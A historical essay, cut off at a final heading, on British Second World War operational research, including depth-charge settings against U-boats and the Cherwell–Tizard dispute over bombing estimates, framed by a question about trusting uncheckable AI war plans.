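# Counterintuitive operational research advice in the Second World War, and what it says about trusting AI war plans

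## Operational research and the officers it advised, 1937 to 1941

Operational research is the study of military operations, using data and simple mathematics, to advise the people who run them. British scientists developed it in the Royal Air Force (RAF) in the late 1930s. During the Second World War it spread to the Royal Navy, the British Army and the American services, and Americans came to call it operations research. Most of the researchers were civilians. They worked in small groups called operational research sections, each based at a command headquarters and reporting to its commander.

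Some of the scientists' advice was counterintuitive to experienced officers. Scientists told RAF crews to set depth charges (underwater explosives used against submarines) to explode much nearer the surface, and they told the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the Royal Navy, to sail merchant ships in larger convoys. This record bears on whether commanders should act on war plans from an AI system that outperforms the best human experts when nobody at headquarters can check its reasons.

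Morse and Kimball, who were members of the US Navy's wartime group, defined the work in *Methods of Operations Research* (1951) as "a scientific method of providing executive departments with a quantitative basis for decisions". They wrote that the officer also has to weigh morale, politics and tradition, and that the researcher "does not and should not make the decision". Much of the wartime work consisted of collecting data and doing basic statistics, and the sophisticated mathematics came after the war, according to *The Origins of OR*, a short history from INFORMS, the American professional society for the field.

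### From radar trials to command headquarters

Operational research had forerunners in the First World War. Thomas Edison studied the statistics of submarine attacks for the US Navy to plan safer routes for merchant ships. The Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research* finds no clear effect on what the Navy did, and a later generation had to rediscover his methods.

The continuous history of operational research starts with radar. In May 1935 a handful of scientists under Robert Watson-Watt began experiments on the Suffolk coast, and by the end of July they could detect a known aircraft 39 miles away. But a fighter pilot also needed to know where to fly to intercept a bomber. According to the Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), Henry Tizard, who chaired the ministry's scientific committee on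 air defence, set up trials at Biggin Hill airfield in 1936. There a small team of RAF officers and one scientist, B. G. Dickins, worked out how to use radar reports to steer fighters towards a bomber. The trials lasted between eighteen months and two years. Fighter Command adopted the method, which the official history calls "the technique that won the Battle of Britain".

A second team, at the Bawdsey radar station, studied the filter room, where staff combined reports from several stations into a single track for each raid. The stations measured distance well but direction badly, so the team recommended relying less on bearings and locating aircraft by where the distances from two stations crossed. In tests at the radar sets, RAF operators with six months of daily practice did better than the scientists. The phrase "operational research" dates from this work, around the time of the 1938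 air exercises, and apparently came from A. P. Rowe, the station's superintendent.

In the summer of 1939 Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding, head of Fighter Command, saw the filter-room team at work during exercises and asked for a permanent section at his headquarters in Stanmore. By the outbreak of war he had one, under Harold Larnder. The Air Ministry put civilians there because hardly anyone outside Bawdsey understood radar, and RAF technical officers tended to care more about the equipment than about how it changed the fighting. But by 1941, according to INFORMS, the term "operational research" had come to cover research on tactics and planning whether or not it involved much new technology.

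### Blackett, Williams and the two campaigns

Patrick Blackett (1897–1974) did more than anyone to spread operational research beyond Fighter Command. He was a naval officer before he became a physicist, and Naval Submarine League reviewers say he saw action at Jutland in 1916. After the First World War he went to Cambridge and worked under Ernest Rutherford. According to INFORMS's *Patrick M. S. Blackett*, he helped to build a cloud chamber that took a photograph whenever a subatomic particle passed through it, which largely earned him the 1948 Nobel Prize, and he sat on Tizard's committee from the mid-1930s.

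In August 1940 the Army's Anti-Aircraft Command asked Patrick Blackett to assemble a group of scientists. Its head, General Pile, had admitted that his guns were not doing well, and the physiologist A. V. Hill had introduced the two men, according to the International Churchill Society (2022). The team, known as "Blackett's circus", studied how closely to group the guns, where to put them, and how to smooth the rough plots of early radar so that gunnery computers built for exact visual data could use them. The Naval Submarine League credits the work with cutting the number of rounds fired per aircraft shot down from 20,000 to 4,000. But radar for aiming guns was new and the crews were still getting used to it, so the scientists' work is unlikely to account for the whole fall.

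Blackett moved to RAF Coastal Command as scientific adviser in March 1941, and a formal section under him followed in June. One recruit, quoted by HistoryNet, counted seventeen people, including eight physiologists and biologists, one of them an authority on oyster reproduction. The physicists included E. J. Williams (1903–1945), a Welsh professor at Aberystwyth. He made the best-known study of depth-charge settings, ran the section's research after Blackett left, and later worked on U-boat problems for the Navy. He was not the E. C. Williams who led the filter-room team at Bawdsey.

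Coastal Command flew the RAF's maritime patrols. Its chief until June 1941, Sir Frederick Bowhill, explained in *Despatch by ACM Sir Frederick W Bowhill* (1947) that the Admiralty set policy for the war at sea and he deployed the aircraft to carry it out. The enemy was the U-boat, the German submarine, which ran on diesel engines on the surface and on batteries underwater. The batteries gave it only a few knots for any length of time, so its crew stayed on the surface when they could and often attacked from there at night. Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys escorted by warships. A U-boat captain who found a convoy followed it and reported by radio, and his headquarters sent other boats to join him in a wolf pack, which attacked together with torpedoes. A patrolling aircraft could disrupt this by forcing a U-boat to dive, after which it was usually too slow to keep up with the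 convoy, or by attacking it in the short interval before it got well below the surface.

In his memoirs, Churchill called the Battle of the Atlantic "the dominating factor all through the war", as quoted in Fortune's *When logistics beat strategy* (2013). How much the scientists contributed to winning it is disputed. The article reviews a history by Paul Kennedy that gives less credit to Blackett and the Bletchley Park codebreakers than to new weapons, convoy tactics and the aircraft that closed the gap in mid-ocean air cover.

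Bomber Command got its section in September 1941, under Dickins. The Command's crews flew to Germany mostly at night, because German fighters had shot down too many of them by day. In 1941 each crew navigated more or less alone, by compass, clock and any stars or ground they could see, and many dropped their bombs miles from the target. From March 1942, a radio aid called Gee let navigators work out their position from the differences in arrival time between pulses from pairs of ground stations, at ranges of up to about 300 miles. Oboe, which the Pathfinder Force began using that December, was more accurate. Two ground stations measured the aircraft's distance, kept it on course and signalled when to release. But a pair of stations could handle only one aircraft at a time, so Oboe crews dropped flares or marker bombs for the rest to aim at.

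On the way to their targets and back, the bombers faced radar-guided night fighters and anti-aircraft guns. From 1942 Bomber Command used the bomber stream, in which many aircraft flew one route close together in time, to overwhelm the defences. Staff tracked the loss rate, the share of sorties lost. A sortie is one operational flight by one aircraft.

### "Scientists at the Operational Level"

On 16 September 1941 Blackett spoke to senior Admiralty staff about what an operational research section was for. *Scientists at the Operational Level* (1941) came out of this talk. According to the Royal Society's archive record, the talk and the paper led the Admiralty to make him its Chief Adviser on Operational Research from 10 December. The Air Ministry, which reprinted the paper, dates his naval department to January 1942.

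Blackett began by pointing out that the best evidence on how the war was going was in the signals, track charts, combat reports and weather records held in operations rooms. Security rules kept these records from the technical establishments that designed weapons, so scientists who wanted to use them had to work in the operations rooms. The officers already there were not trained in probability, and the ablest had commands to run.

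He then described a typical job. The scientists take the records of some operation, such as six months of air attacks on U-boats, and try to explain the results numerically from the known performance of the weapons. They consider changing the tactics only after that. He wrote that collecting the figures was very valuable in itself, because it was "not uncommon for operational staffs to be unacquainted with what is actually being achieved".

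One of his examples shows the kind of error he had in mind. A technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B. Over some period A scores two successes and B scores four. Has the department got it wrong? Blackett's tool was the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of seeing exactly x successes when the average is m:

P(x) = e^(−m) · m^x / x!

He left the sum undone, but it is short. Suppose crews used the two weapons equally often and the department was right. Then A should collect 1.5 successes for every one of B's, so each success has a 60 per cent chance of being A's. Out of six successes, the chance that A gets two or fewer is

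0.4⁶ + 6(0.6)(0.4⁵) + 15(0.6²)(0.4⁴) ≈ 0.18

The better weapon would do this badly, or worse, nearly one time in five, so an officer who scrapped A because of that record would be acting on very little evidence.

Blackett also wrote that the scientist "very often" concludes that the common-sense view was right, and can then back it with figures and give people more confidence in it. Popular accounts tend to leave this out and retell the surprising recommendations, which are a selection from a body of work that often confirmed what officers already thought. Blackett hoped that numbers would help the services "avoid running the war by gusts of emotion".

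According to the Air Ministry, the paper inspired the US Navy to set up an analytical group on U-boats in 1942, and later that year Bomber Command's scientists trained a similar section for the American Eighth Air Force in Britain. By March 1945 about 200 scientific officers were doing operational research in the RAF's commands at home and overseas. Their standing with commanders varied between headquarters.

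### Guns on merchant ships

Morse and Kimball illustrate the method with a case from early in the war, when enemy aircraft seriously damaged a great many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. Anti-aircraft guns were the obvious remedy, and the authorities put them on some of the ships. But the guns were expensive, other units wanted them, and a single gun with a barely trained crew had little chance of hitting anything. The argument over whether to continue lasted nearly a year. The only advantage everyone could see was that sailors felt safer with the guns.

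When analysts went through the reports, they found that the gunners had shot down the attacker in only about 4 per cent of attacks. This was the wrong measure for deciding whether to remove the guns, because the Navy had put them there to keep the ships afloat, and a pilot under fire might bomb badly even if nobody hit him. So the analysts compared ships that had fired at their attackers with ships that had not, either because they had no gun or because they did not use it.

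In low-level attacks, 25 per cent of the ships that did not fire back were sunk, compared with 10 per cent of those that did. These figures come from a retelling of Morse and Kimball's book on Naval Gazing, a naval-history site, and they fit Morse and Kimball's own remark that the guns cut the chance of sinking "by a factor of more than 2". Results for dive-bombing were similar. For every hundred attacks, the gunners shot down four aircraft and saved about fifteen ships.

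The comparison is imperfect because nobody chose at random which ships would fire. A crew surprised by an aircraft would neither shoot nor have time to turn the ship, so some of those sinkings may be due to surprise rather than the lack of gunfire. Still, if surprise explained half of the gap, the guns would have saved seven or eight ships in every hundred attacks, a large saving in ships and cargo compared with the price of a gun. Morse and Kimball, who do not name the analysts, say that the figures settled the argument.

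### Surprising advice and uncheckable advice

An officer who had wanted the guns removed could follow every step of this reasoning. He might not have thought of counting ships, but once someone had suggested it he could pull the same reports, recount them, and raise the objection about surprise himself. Morse and Kimball describe an even simpler case. Soldiers at a field mess queued to wash their kits in two tubs and rinse them in two more, and washing took three times as long as rinsing. A newly arrived researcher suggested using three tubs for washing and one for rinsing. Morse and Kimball wrote that "Anyone could have seen it", but nobody had until then. If a rinse takes one minute and a wash takes three, two washing tubs serve two men every three minutes and three serve three, which is as many as one rinsing tub can handle. The flow should therefore rise by half, and in practice the queue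 more or less vanished.

The sections wanted their readers to be able to check their work in this way. In 1943 Larnder, by then at Coastal Command, set out how its scientists should write reports in a paper that the Air Ministry also reprinted. Each summary had to state the method, the factors considered and how reliable the findings were, so that readers could judge the result for themselves. He also told his scientists to consult officers during an investigation, since officers knew things that scientists didn't.

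Few air marshals could have done the Poisson calculation, but one who doubted it could show it to another scientist, or order a trial of the new tactic and see what happened. Such checks take time and access to the records, and they can still miss an error in the data, but they give a doubter a way to test the advice.

So a conclusion can be surprising even when anyone can check the reasoning behind it. A plan is opaque when the people who must act on it cannot reconstruct or check the reasons for it, and an opaque plan need not be surprising. A commander might find its orders sensible and still not know why the planner preferred them to the alternatives. If he doubts the plan, he can ask how earlier plans from the same source turned out, and he may be able to try part of it on a small scale, but he can't go through the figures and assumptions behind it to look for a mistake.

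## Shallower depth charges against U-boats, 1941 to 1942

In the first two years of the war Coastal Command's aircraft almost never sank a U-boat. E. J. Williams joined Blackett's section in 1941 and set out to explain why. The historian Colin Baxter, who used the Command's files for a 2021 article, says Williams found two sinkings in 215 attacks up to May 1941. The Air Ministry's official history of operational research in the RAF, which covers attacks up to August, gives about 1 per cent as definite sinkings, 2.5 per cent as probable sinkings and another 15 per cent as causing some damage.

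The crews had started the war with a 100-pound anti-submarine bomb. In December 1939 one crew mistook a British submarine, HMS Snapper, for an enemy and hit her at the base of the conning tower, the raised structure amidships. *Aircraft versus submarine* (Körner, 2014) lists the damage as four broken light bulbs. In August 1940 the Command obtained 700 of the Navy's 450-pound depth charges, but crews could drop them only at low height and low speed. A 250-pound version without these limits became the main weapon.

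Crews usually released several charges, called a stick, along the aircraft's line of flight. Each charge sank to a preset depth and exploded. It would almost certainly sink a submarine within its lethal radius, which was only 15 to 20 feet for the 250-pound charge in experiments.

### A setting for the average U-boat

At the start of the war, aircrews normally set their depth charges to explode at 100 or 150 feet. According to a Lancaster University website on the section's work, planners chose that depth by working out how far a U-boat could dive after its crew saw the aircraft and before the charges exploded.

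The premise that U-boats usually saw the aircraft first was sound. Coastal Command's scientists reviewed all sightings up to May 1941 and found that nearly 40 per cent of the U-boats were already diving when the aircraft's crew first saw them. Another 20 per cent had only a periscope above water, so at least 60 per cent had spotted the aircraft first. An aircraft flying at 150 miles an hour takes 48 seconds to cover two miles, and a boat sinking at 2 feet a second would be nearly 100 feet down by then. An officer who had seen U-boats disappear before he could reach them would have expected the next one to be deep too.

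### Williams's answer

Williams looked at how long each U-boat had been out of sight when the crew attacked. In about 40 per cent of attacks, the boat was still visible or had disappeared less than 15 seconds earlier. These boats were on the surface or just below it, so a charge that exploded at 100 feet was too far beneath them to do serious damage.

The other boats really were deeper, but the aircrew no longer knew where they were. A submerged U-boat kept moving and could turn, so the area it could be in grew every second. Williams estimated that a boat partly visible or only just under was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been out of sight for more than fifteen seconds. He blamed the poor results largely on "too much attention having been given to the long submerged U-boat".

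An invented example shows how a depth setting can be right for the average U-boat and still sink almost none. Suppose crews attack ten U-boats, each boat descends at 2 feet a second when it dives, and a depth charge has a lethal radius of 20 feet. Four of the ten are visible or have been out of sight for fifteen seconds or less, in line with Williams's 40 per cent.

| Seconds out of sight | Depth in feet | Within 20 feet of a charge set to 100? | Within 20 feet of a charge set to 25? |
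|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (two boats) | On the surface | No | Yes |
| 10 | 20 | No | Yes |
| 15 | 30 | No | Yes |
| 40 | 80 | Yes | No |
| 50 | 100 | Yes | No |
| 65 | 130 | No | No |
| 80 | 160 | No | No |
| 110 | 220 | No | No |
| 130 | 260 | No | No |

The average depth of the ten boats is 100 feet, but a charge set to 100 feet explodes at the right level for only two of them. Those two have been out of sight for 40 and 50 seconds, so at 6 knots, or about 10 feet a second, they could be 400 or 500 feet from where the crew last saw them. A charge set to 25 feet explodes at the right level for four boats, including the two on the surface, whose hulls reach perhaps 15 feet down. The crew can see those two and knows roughly where the other two are.

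Suppose that a stick at the right depth has one chance in five of sinking a boat that is visible or has been gone for ten seconds. Suppose too that the chance then falls in proportion to the area the boat could have reached, which grows with the square of the time. The chance is then one-sixteenth as large after 40 seconds and one-twenty-fifth as large after 50. With the 100-foot setting, the expected number of sinkings in the ten attacks is

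0.2 × (1/16 + 1/25) ≈ 0.02

With the 25-foot setting it is

0.2 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2.25) ≈ 0.69

That is one sinking in nearly 500 attacks, compared with one in about 15. The one-in-five figure is a guess, but it does not affect the ratio of more than thirty to one. That ratio depends on how fast a crew loses track of a diving boat, and real crews may have lost track more slowly. Williams himself forecast a lower ratio. According to Baxter, he expected that a setting of 25 feet or less, with the charges in each stick spaced more closely, would raise the share of attacks that sank a U-boat from 1 or 2 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent.

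Sinking time made deep settings even worse. NavWeaps, a naval reference site, gives a sinking speed of 7 feet a second for an older British naval charge still in service in 1940. At that speed, a charge takes 14 seconds to reach 100 feet and less than 4 to reach 25. A surfaced U-boat making 10 knots travels about 240 feet in 14 seconds, so a charge set to 100 feet would explode far below the boat and, unless the crew had allowed for the delay, well behind it.

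Coastal Command later included the time since diving in its orders. According to a wartime tactical instruction, transcribed by a contributor to an aviation forum, a larger 600-pound bomb had a good chance of success only if it exploded within 40 seconds of the U-boat submerging. Crews could attack after that if the U-boat was threatening ships or their own flight was nearly over, but the aim then was to give it "at least a bad shaking up".

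### The 25-foot setting had to wait for a new pistol

In 1941 the depth adjuster on British charges had no 25-foot mark, contrary to the best-known version of this story. That version comes from Blackett, whom Baxter quotes as writing after the war that the British had merely moved the adjuster on each charge from 100 feet to 25.

A depth charge was set off by its pistol, which let in sea water as the charge sank. Kirkby (2019), in an engineer's paper on British anti-submarine weapons, says that the naval pistol fired once the water inside reached the pressure of a 50-foot column, so the faster the water entered, the shallower the charge exploded. Bulletpicker's *Pistol, Depth Charge, Mk 10*, on a site that catalogues ordnance, describes a model with three leak holes of different sizes, for 50, 100 and 150 feet. If it needed the same pressure as Kirkby's, no size of hole could have made it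 fire at 25 feet, where the sea pressure is too low, and a different pistol had to be designed.

The depth setting changed in stages. In the summer of 1941 the Admiralty's Anti-Submarine Warfare Committee accepted Williams's report and, as a first step, changed the setting from 100 feet to 50. The Lancaster site dates the 50-foot setting to the end of 1941. The official history doesn't mention that setting, and says that when Williams wrote, nobody could make the charge explode above 100 feet. That may well have been true when he drafted the report but out of date a few months later. All three accounts date the 25-foot setting only to the summer of 1942, and the official history dates the pistol to July.

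Fifty feet was a poor compromise. With a lethal radius of 20 feet, a charge that exploded at 50 feet could sink a boat between about 30 and 70 feet down. A boat diving at 2 feet a second would be at those depths fifteen to thirty-five seconds after submerging, so the charge would still miss the surfaced boats Williams cared about most. According to the Lancaster site, fuse errors could push the explosion down to about 65 feet, which would have put even more boats near the surface out of reach.

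In February 1942 Captain George Creasy, the Admiralty's Director of Anti-Submarine Warfare, wrote to Coastal Command that if crews had had the 25-foot setting and a better explosive over the previous six months, "a large proportion" of the U-boats listed as seriously damaged would have been sunk.

### The argument over Torpex

The better explosive was Torpex, a mixture of TNT, aluminium powder and the powerful new explosive RDX. It replaced Amatol, which dated from the First World War. The section wanted Torpex for its larger lethal radius. According to the official history, the chance of a U-boat lying partly inside the lethal sphere varied as the cube of its radius, so a radius 20 per cent larger would raise lethality by about 75 per cent (1.2³ ≈ 1.73).

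It was uncertain how far a stronger filling would extend the lethal radius. According to the Lancaster site, the Admiralty believed that an explosion's force fell in inverse proportion to distance, while the section found that it fell more like the inverse square. Blackett reckoned that Torpex would give a 250-pound charge 75 per cent more explosive energy. If the Admiralty was right, the lethal radius would grow by 75 per cent, and by the cube rule the chance of a kill would rise more than fivefold. On the section's figures, the radius would grow by about a third and the chance of a kill would slightly more than double. The section therefore had less reason than the Admiralty to expect a stronger explosive to solve the problem, and more reason to care about charge depth and spacing.

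The section still pressed hard for Torpex. Air Marshal Sir Philip Joubert, who had taken over Coastal Command from Bowhill in June 1941, asked the Air Ministry for RDX that September. Within a week it offered him Minol, a weaker explosive. In December he wrote again that the lethal distance of his charges was "so small as to make kills practically unobtainable". The Air Ministry replied that RDX was scarce, that Bomber Command's bombs needed it, and that the supply would not increase much for at least a year. The director of armament development at the Ministry of Aircraft Production doubted the figures for Torpex because they came from a few small tests.

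Joubert showed that second reply to Blackett, who called it misleading. On 3 January 1942 Blackett wrote that the director might be playing down Torpex, "possibly unconsciously", to protect the supply for RAF bombs. He urged Joubert to keep asking the Air Ministry to give up some of the RDX it wanted for "their big and beautiful bombs". The Navy could then spare enough Torpex for about 260 aircraft charges a month, roughly what Coastal Command used, which left nothing for a reserve. In 1941, according to the official history, the Navy's torpedoes and its Hedgehog, a launcher that threw small charges ahead of a warship, had priority over aircraft depth charges.

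The first Torpex charges reached the squadrons at the end of April 1942, and by June about 150 were arriving each week. The Command gave the first batch to the squadrons with the best attack records. This was a sensible use of a scarce weapon, but it makes the early results hard to interpret, because those squadrons would probably have sunk more U-boats than the others even with the old filling.

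### What the prisoners suspected

Blackett used the depth setting as an example of how much a small change in tactics could do. By his account, captured U-boat crews thought the British had introduced a much more powerful explosive, when only the setting had changed. Baxter cites Blackett's own postwar book for this, but no interrogation report.

The dates don't fit Blackett's account. Coastal Command began using Torpex, a new and much more powerful explosive, in April 1942, but the 25-foot pistol did not arrive until July. Some squadrons had therefore been dropping Torpex for more than two months before a German crew could have met a charge exploding at 25 feet. Crews captured earlier might have noticed the 50-foot setting, but this was not the change Blackett described. Torpex was still scarce in the summer of 1942 and had not reached the more distant stations, so some prisoners may have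 survived an attack with a shallow setting and the old filling. In general, though, the prisoners were right about the explosive. Blackett had good reason to know this, because he had spent January 1942 trying to get Torpex for Coastal Command.

### From 2 per cent to 40 per cent

Sources give very different figures for the improvement, partly because they refer to different years and don't all use the same measure. The official history's percentages for 1941 and 1944 cover only attacks on visible U-boats, while its figures from Williams's report cover every attack.

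| Period | Attacks that sank a U-boat | Source |
|---|---|---|
| To August 1941 | About 1 per cent, and 2.5 per cent more "probably" | Official history |
| 1941, visible boats | 2 to 3 per cent | Official history |
| July to December 1942 | 7 per cent | Lancaster University |
| July to October 1943, visible boats | 30 per cent | Baxter |
| 1944, visible boats | About 40 per cent | Official history |

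Timothy Walton, an independent scholar, gives a figure as high as 60 per cent for the last months of the war, when crews found few U-boats on the surface. Baxter's figure is over 45 per cent. Walton used the history of the section by its later head, C. H. Waddington.

Against Williams's baseline of 1 or 2 per cent, 7 per cent is roughly a fivefold improvement, and the 10 to 20 per cent he forecast would have been tenfold. At the end of 1942, with the 25-foot setting and Torpex both in use, results were still below 10 per cent. Coastal Command exceeded 20 per cent in 1943, but much else had changed by then.

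The depth setting alone can't explain much of the rise in lethality. It came into use within three months of Torpex, and Hendrie's *The Cinderella Service* (2006), a history of Coastal Command, treats the new explosive and the shallower pistol together as improvements of the same year. Joubert thought the shallower setting had probably done at least as much as the explosive. If all of the improvement by the end of 1942 came from these two changes, together they roughly tripled lethality. Over the next two years, lethality rose nearly sixfold with the same standard charge and broadly the same setting. The depth setting still mattered for these later gains, because better aim would have achieved very little with charges that exploded 100 feet down.

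Joubert was disappointed, because he had expected at least 20 per cent of attacks to end in a sinking, and he blamed the weapon. In August 1942 he told the Admiralty that one of his own aircraft had made an apparently accurate attack on a British submarine, HMS Talisman, which had sailed on undisturbed. Captain Clarke, Creasy's successor, replied that Talisman had been 47 feet down, that the charges had fallen across her stern, and that repairs would take at least two weeks. If the charges were set to 25 feet, they exploded about 20 feet above her, at the edge of the 19-foot lethal radius that the scientists claimed for Torpex, and the result was close to what they would have predicted.

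The section thought bad aim was the main problem. Crews believed they missed by about 20 yards on average, and Joubert accepted their figure. Photographs later showed that most sticks fell about 60 yards (180 feet) ahead of the conning tower. That was about nine times the lethal radius, and no likely change of explosive would have made up for it. Crews had little chance to learn from experience, since an attack came about once in every 500 hours of flying. Once the Command accepted how large the errors were, it made practice bombing much more rigorous, and the scientists used the photographs to improve the length and spacing of the sticks.

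Joubert instead backed the 600-pound bomb, and no scientist from the section attended the meeting that approved it. The bomb sank one U-boat in 1943. By the end of the war Coastal Command had dropped 97 of these bombs in 28 attacks, compared with 5,790 Torpex charges in 1,170 attacks. Waddington called the decision to develop the bomb "almost certainly a mistake", but the argument continued because the lethal radius of a Torpex charge was uncertain. A 1944 assessment put it at up to 42 feet when two charges fell on either side of a hull, so the scientists' figure may have been wrong for the most accurate attacks.

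German tactics also contributed to the rise. From the spring of 1943 many U-boat captains stayed on the surface and fired at their attackers. Coastal Command lost about 11 per cent of its attacking aircraft this way in July and August, but the crews had a target they could see.

### What the officers already knew

Williams's report cites a paper of December 1939 that had already said aircraft should concentrate on U-boats at the surface and warned that attacks on long-submerged boats would achieve little. According to the official history, the paper probably came from an analysis section attached to one of the RAF's armament groups. Coastal Command's Air Staff, who planned its operations, also knew how important surfaced targets were. Even so, the settings and time delays stayed as they were, and the official history doesn't explain why.

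So the two sides agreed about the target. Williams added a count of how many boats had been near the surface in past attacks, an estimate of how much more valuable each was as a target, and a comparison of the depth setting with the charge's lethal radius, which showed that the existing setting could hardly ever sink them. His conclusion about the setting was new, but an officer who already believed the premise could check the rest against the Command's own attack reports.

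Bowhill had also demanded better weapons before the scientists arrived. In December 1939 an Air Ministry committee agreed that RDX would make the anti-submarine bomb more powerful, but supply problems prevented the change then too.

Camouflage has a similar history. In the spring of 1941 Coastal Command's No. 15 Group, which covered the sea west of Britain, asked permission to paint the undersides of its Wellingtons and Whitleys light blue. The bombers were painted the RAF's standard matt black, which suited night flights over German searchlights. But U-boat lookouts in the Atlantic usually saw aircraft from below, against a bright, overcast sky, where black stood out.

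The section encouraged the trials and worked out why white paint should help. Under an overcast sky, the light reaching an aircraft's underside comes up from the sea and is about one-twentieth as strong as the light of the sky behind it. Even a surface that reflected all of it would look dark against the sky, so no paint could hide the aircraft completely, but white would show up least. By the end of 1941 the Command's anti-submarine aircraft had white undersides and sides.

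According to Baxter, Williams calculated that a white aircraft would catch a U-boat on the surface 30 per cent more often than a black one. Walton reports a 20 per cent improvement in practice, and notes that U-boat crews were also becoming less well trained, which may account for some of it. The paint and the shallow setting complemented each other, because a charge exploding at 25 feet could reach every boat that an aircraft surprised on the surface.

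### A bombsight the section underrated

The scientists were right about the size of the aiming errors but less successful at choosing the remedy. Early in the war, crews judged by eye when to release their charges. The Command had asked for a standard low-level bombsight but had not received one, and people had improvised several. The section chose the most promising of these, wrote detailed instructions for it, and visited stations to help crews use it. The sight failed because it was fixed in the aircraft and worked for only one height, chosen in advance, and a small error in that height spoiled the aim.

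In 1941 the section had also looked at a different design, the Mark III, which worked from how fast the target appeared to swing beneath the aircraft. The section took what the official history calls "a somewhat pessimistic view" of it. The Mark III came into use in mid-1943, or early 1944 by Baxter's account, and was the only visual sight for low-level bombing that succeeded during the war. The section then calculated how crews using it should space their charges. Crews who aimed by eye still sank most of the U-boats that aircraft destroyed with depth charges, and the official history describes their aim as extremely accurate. That can hardly be true of the crews in the earlier photographs, whose sticks fell 60 yards ahead of the conning tower, but it may be true of later crews, after the Command had stepped up its training.

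## Calculations about whole campaigns, 1942 to 1943

Coastal Command's crews attacked U-boats often enough for the scientists to see within months how well a new depth setting or explosive worked. In the same years, scientists gave ministers calculations about whole campaigns, such as how many bombers it would take to break German morale, or how many patrol aircraft would defeat the U-boats on their way to sea. The arithmetic was no harder than Williams's, but several of the inputs were forecasts, and the only way to test the calculations fully was to commit a year's output of aircraft to the campaign.

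### Lord Cherwell's minute

In early 1942 Bomber Command was struggling to justify the aircraft it wanted. D. M. Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, had examined photographs its crews took on raids in June and July 1941. According to an unsigned account on Weapons and Warfare, a military-history site, about a third of crews did not claim to have attacked their main target. Of the rest, only one in three had got within five miles of it, and over the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, only one in ten. So about two in nine of all the aircraft got that close, and over the Ruhr perhaps one in fifteen. The Admiralty wanted long-range bombers to protect shipping, and in February a senior minister, Sir Stafford Cripps, told the House of Commons that the government was reviewing its bombing policy.

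Butt had done this work for Lord Cherwell, formerly Frederick Lindemann, a physicist who was Churchill's personal scientific adviser and ran a statistical section for him. On 30 March 1942 Cherwell sent Churchill a short minute, *Estimation of bombing effect* (Cherwell, 1942), which offered "a simple method of estimating what we could do by bombing Germany". Churchill circulated it to the Defence Committee on 9 April.

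He started from German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns, where a ton of bombs had on average demolished 20 to 40 dwellings and driven 100 to 200 people out of their homes. He expected each new bomber to fly nearly 14 sorties in its lifetime, carrying about 3 tons each time, or roughly 40 tons in all. Factories would build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943, and he assumed that half of their bombs would land on built-up areas. Multiplied out, this comes to

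10,000 bombers × 40 tons × ½ = 200,000 tons

200,000 tons × 100 to 200 people = 20 to 40 million people

Germany had 58 towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and 22 million people lived in them. Cherwell concluded that the bombers could make the great majority of these people, about a third of all Germans, homeless.

Cherwell's calculation ignores the bombs that would fall on houses already in ruins. The Poisson formula that Blackett had recommended to the Admiralty gives a rough correction. If the bombs fell at random across the 58 towns, about 60 per cent of homes would be hit at least once on Cherwell's lower figure, and 84 per cent on his higher one. Both are majorities, so the overlap alone does not overturn his conclusion.

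The weakest step in Cherwell's argument was the last, from lost houses to lost morale. He wrote that people seemed to mind losing their homes more than having friends or even relatives killed. Hull, he said, had shown signs of strain after losing only a tenth of its houses, and the RAF could do ten times as much harm to each German town. He had little doubt that this "would break the spirit of the people". He gave no figures to support this link, and none yet existed for any German town.

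Later retellings have altered the minute. In a recollection quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Henry Tizard*, Cherwell proposes to concentrate on "German working class houses" and destroy fifty per cent of the houses in the larger towns. Neither proposal is in the minute, where one half is the share of bombs that Cherwell expected to hit built-up areas.

### Tizard does the sum again

Sir Henry Tizard, who had set up the Biggin Hill radar trials, replied in *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42* (1942). He argued that the policy could not be decisive before the middle of 1943 and went through Cherwell's inputs one at a time.

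The official production programme up to June 1943 was for 3,585 Wellingtons and 5,219 heavy bombers. Coastal Command was due to get 689 of the Wellingtons, which left 8,115 aircraft for Bomber Command. From experience, Tizard counted on no more than 85 per cent of a programme, so he estimated that Bomber Command would receive about 7,000.

Tizard also objected to Cherwell's figure of 14 sorties per bomber. If every bomber had flown that average by mid-1943, all of them would have been lost, and the Command would end the period no stronger than it had begun. He thought this "quite unthinkable", and reckoned that the Command would drop only half of Cherwell's tonnage. He also did not believe that crews would easily find 58 towns at night under heavy fire. The navigation aid Gee had a limited range, he expected the Germans to learn to jam it soon, and he did not expect newer aids until April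 1943. He therefore assumed that a quarter of the bombs would hit built-up areas.

| Input | Cherwell | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers delivered by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Tons dropped | 400,000 | About 200,000 |
| Share hitting built-up areas | A half | A quarter |
| Tons on built-up areas | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| People made homeless, at 100 to 200 a ton | 20 to 40 million | 5 to 10 million |

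Tizard did not calculate the last line. He wrote that the average German town would suffer three or four times as much as Hull or Birmingham had. He expected this to be "most damaging" but not to decide the war unless the Russians defeated Germany on land or at least stopped its advance. He was right about Gee, which the Germans were generally jamming over Germany after August 1942, and a little pessimistic about its successors, since Oboe came into use that December.

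Blackett, by now at the Admiralty, estimated that Cherwell's result was about six times too high. The Admiralty wanted some of the same aircraft for the Atlantic, which gave the Air Staff a reason to discount his opinion, but his estimate was not far from Tizard's factor of four.

Cherwell (1942), in *Letter, Lord Cherwell to Henry Tizard, 22/4/42*, answered that even on Tizard's low figures, bombing would be catastrophic for Germany. He said he had used the round figure of 10,000 "partly to save the Prime Minister the trouble of making arithmetical calculations". He conceded little except that his numbers were imprecise. Tizard had never denied that the damage would be terrible, but he doubted that it would end the war, and Cherwell's reply did not settle that question.

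### Why the minute prevailed

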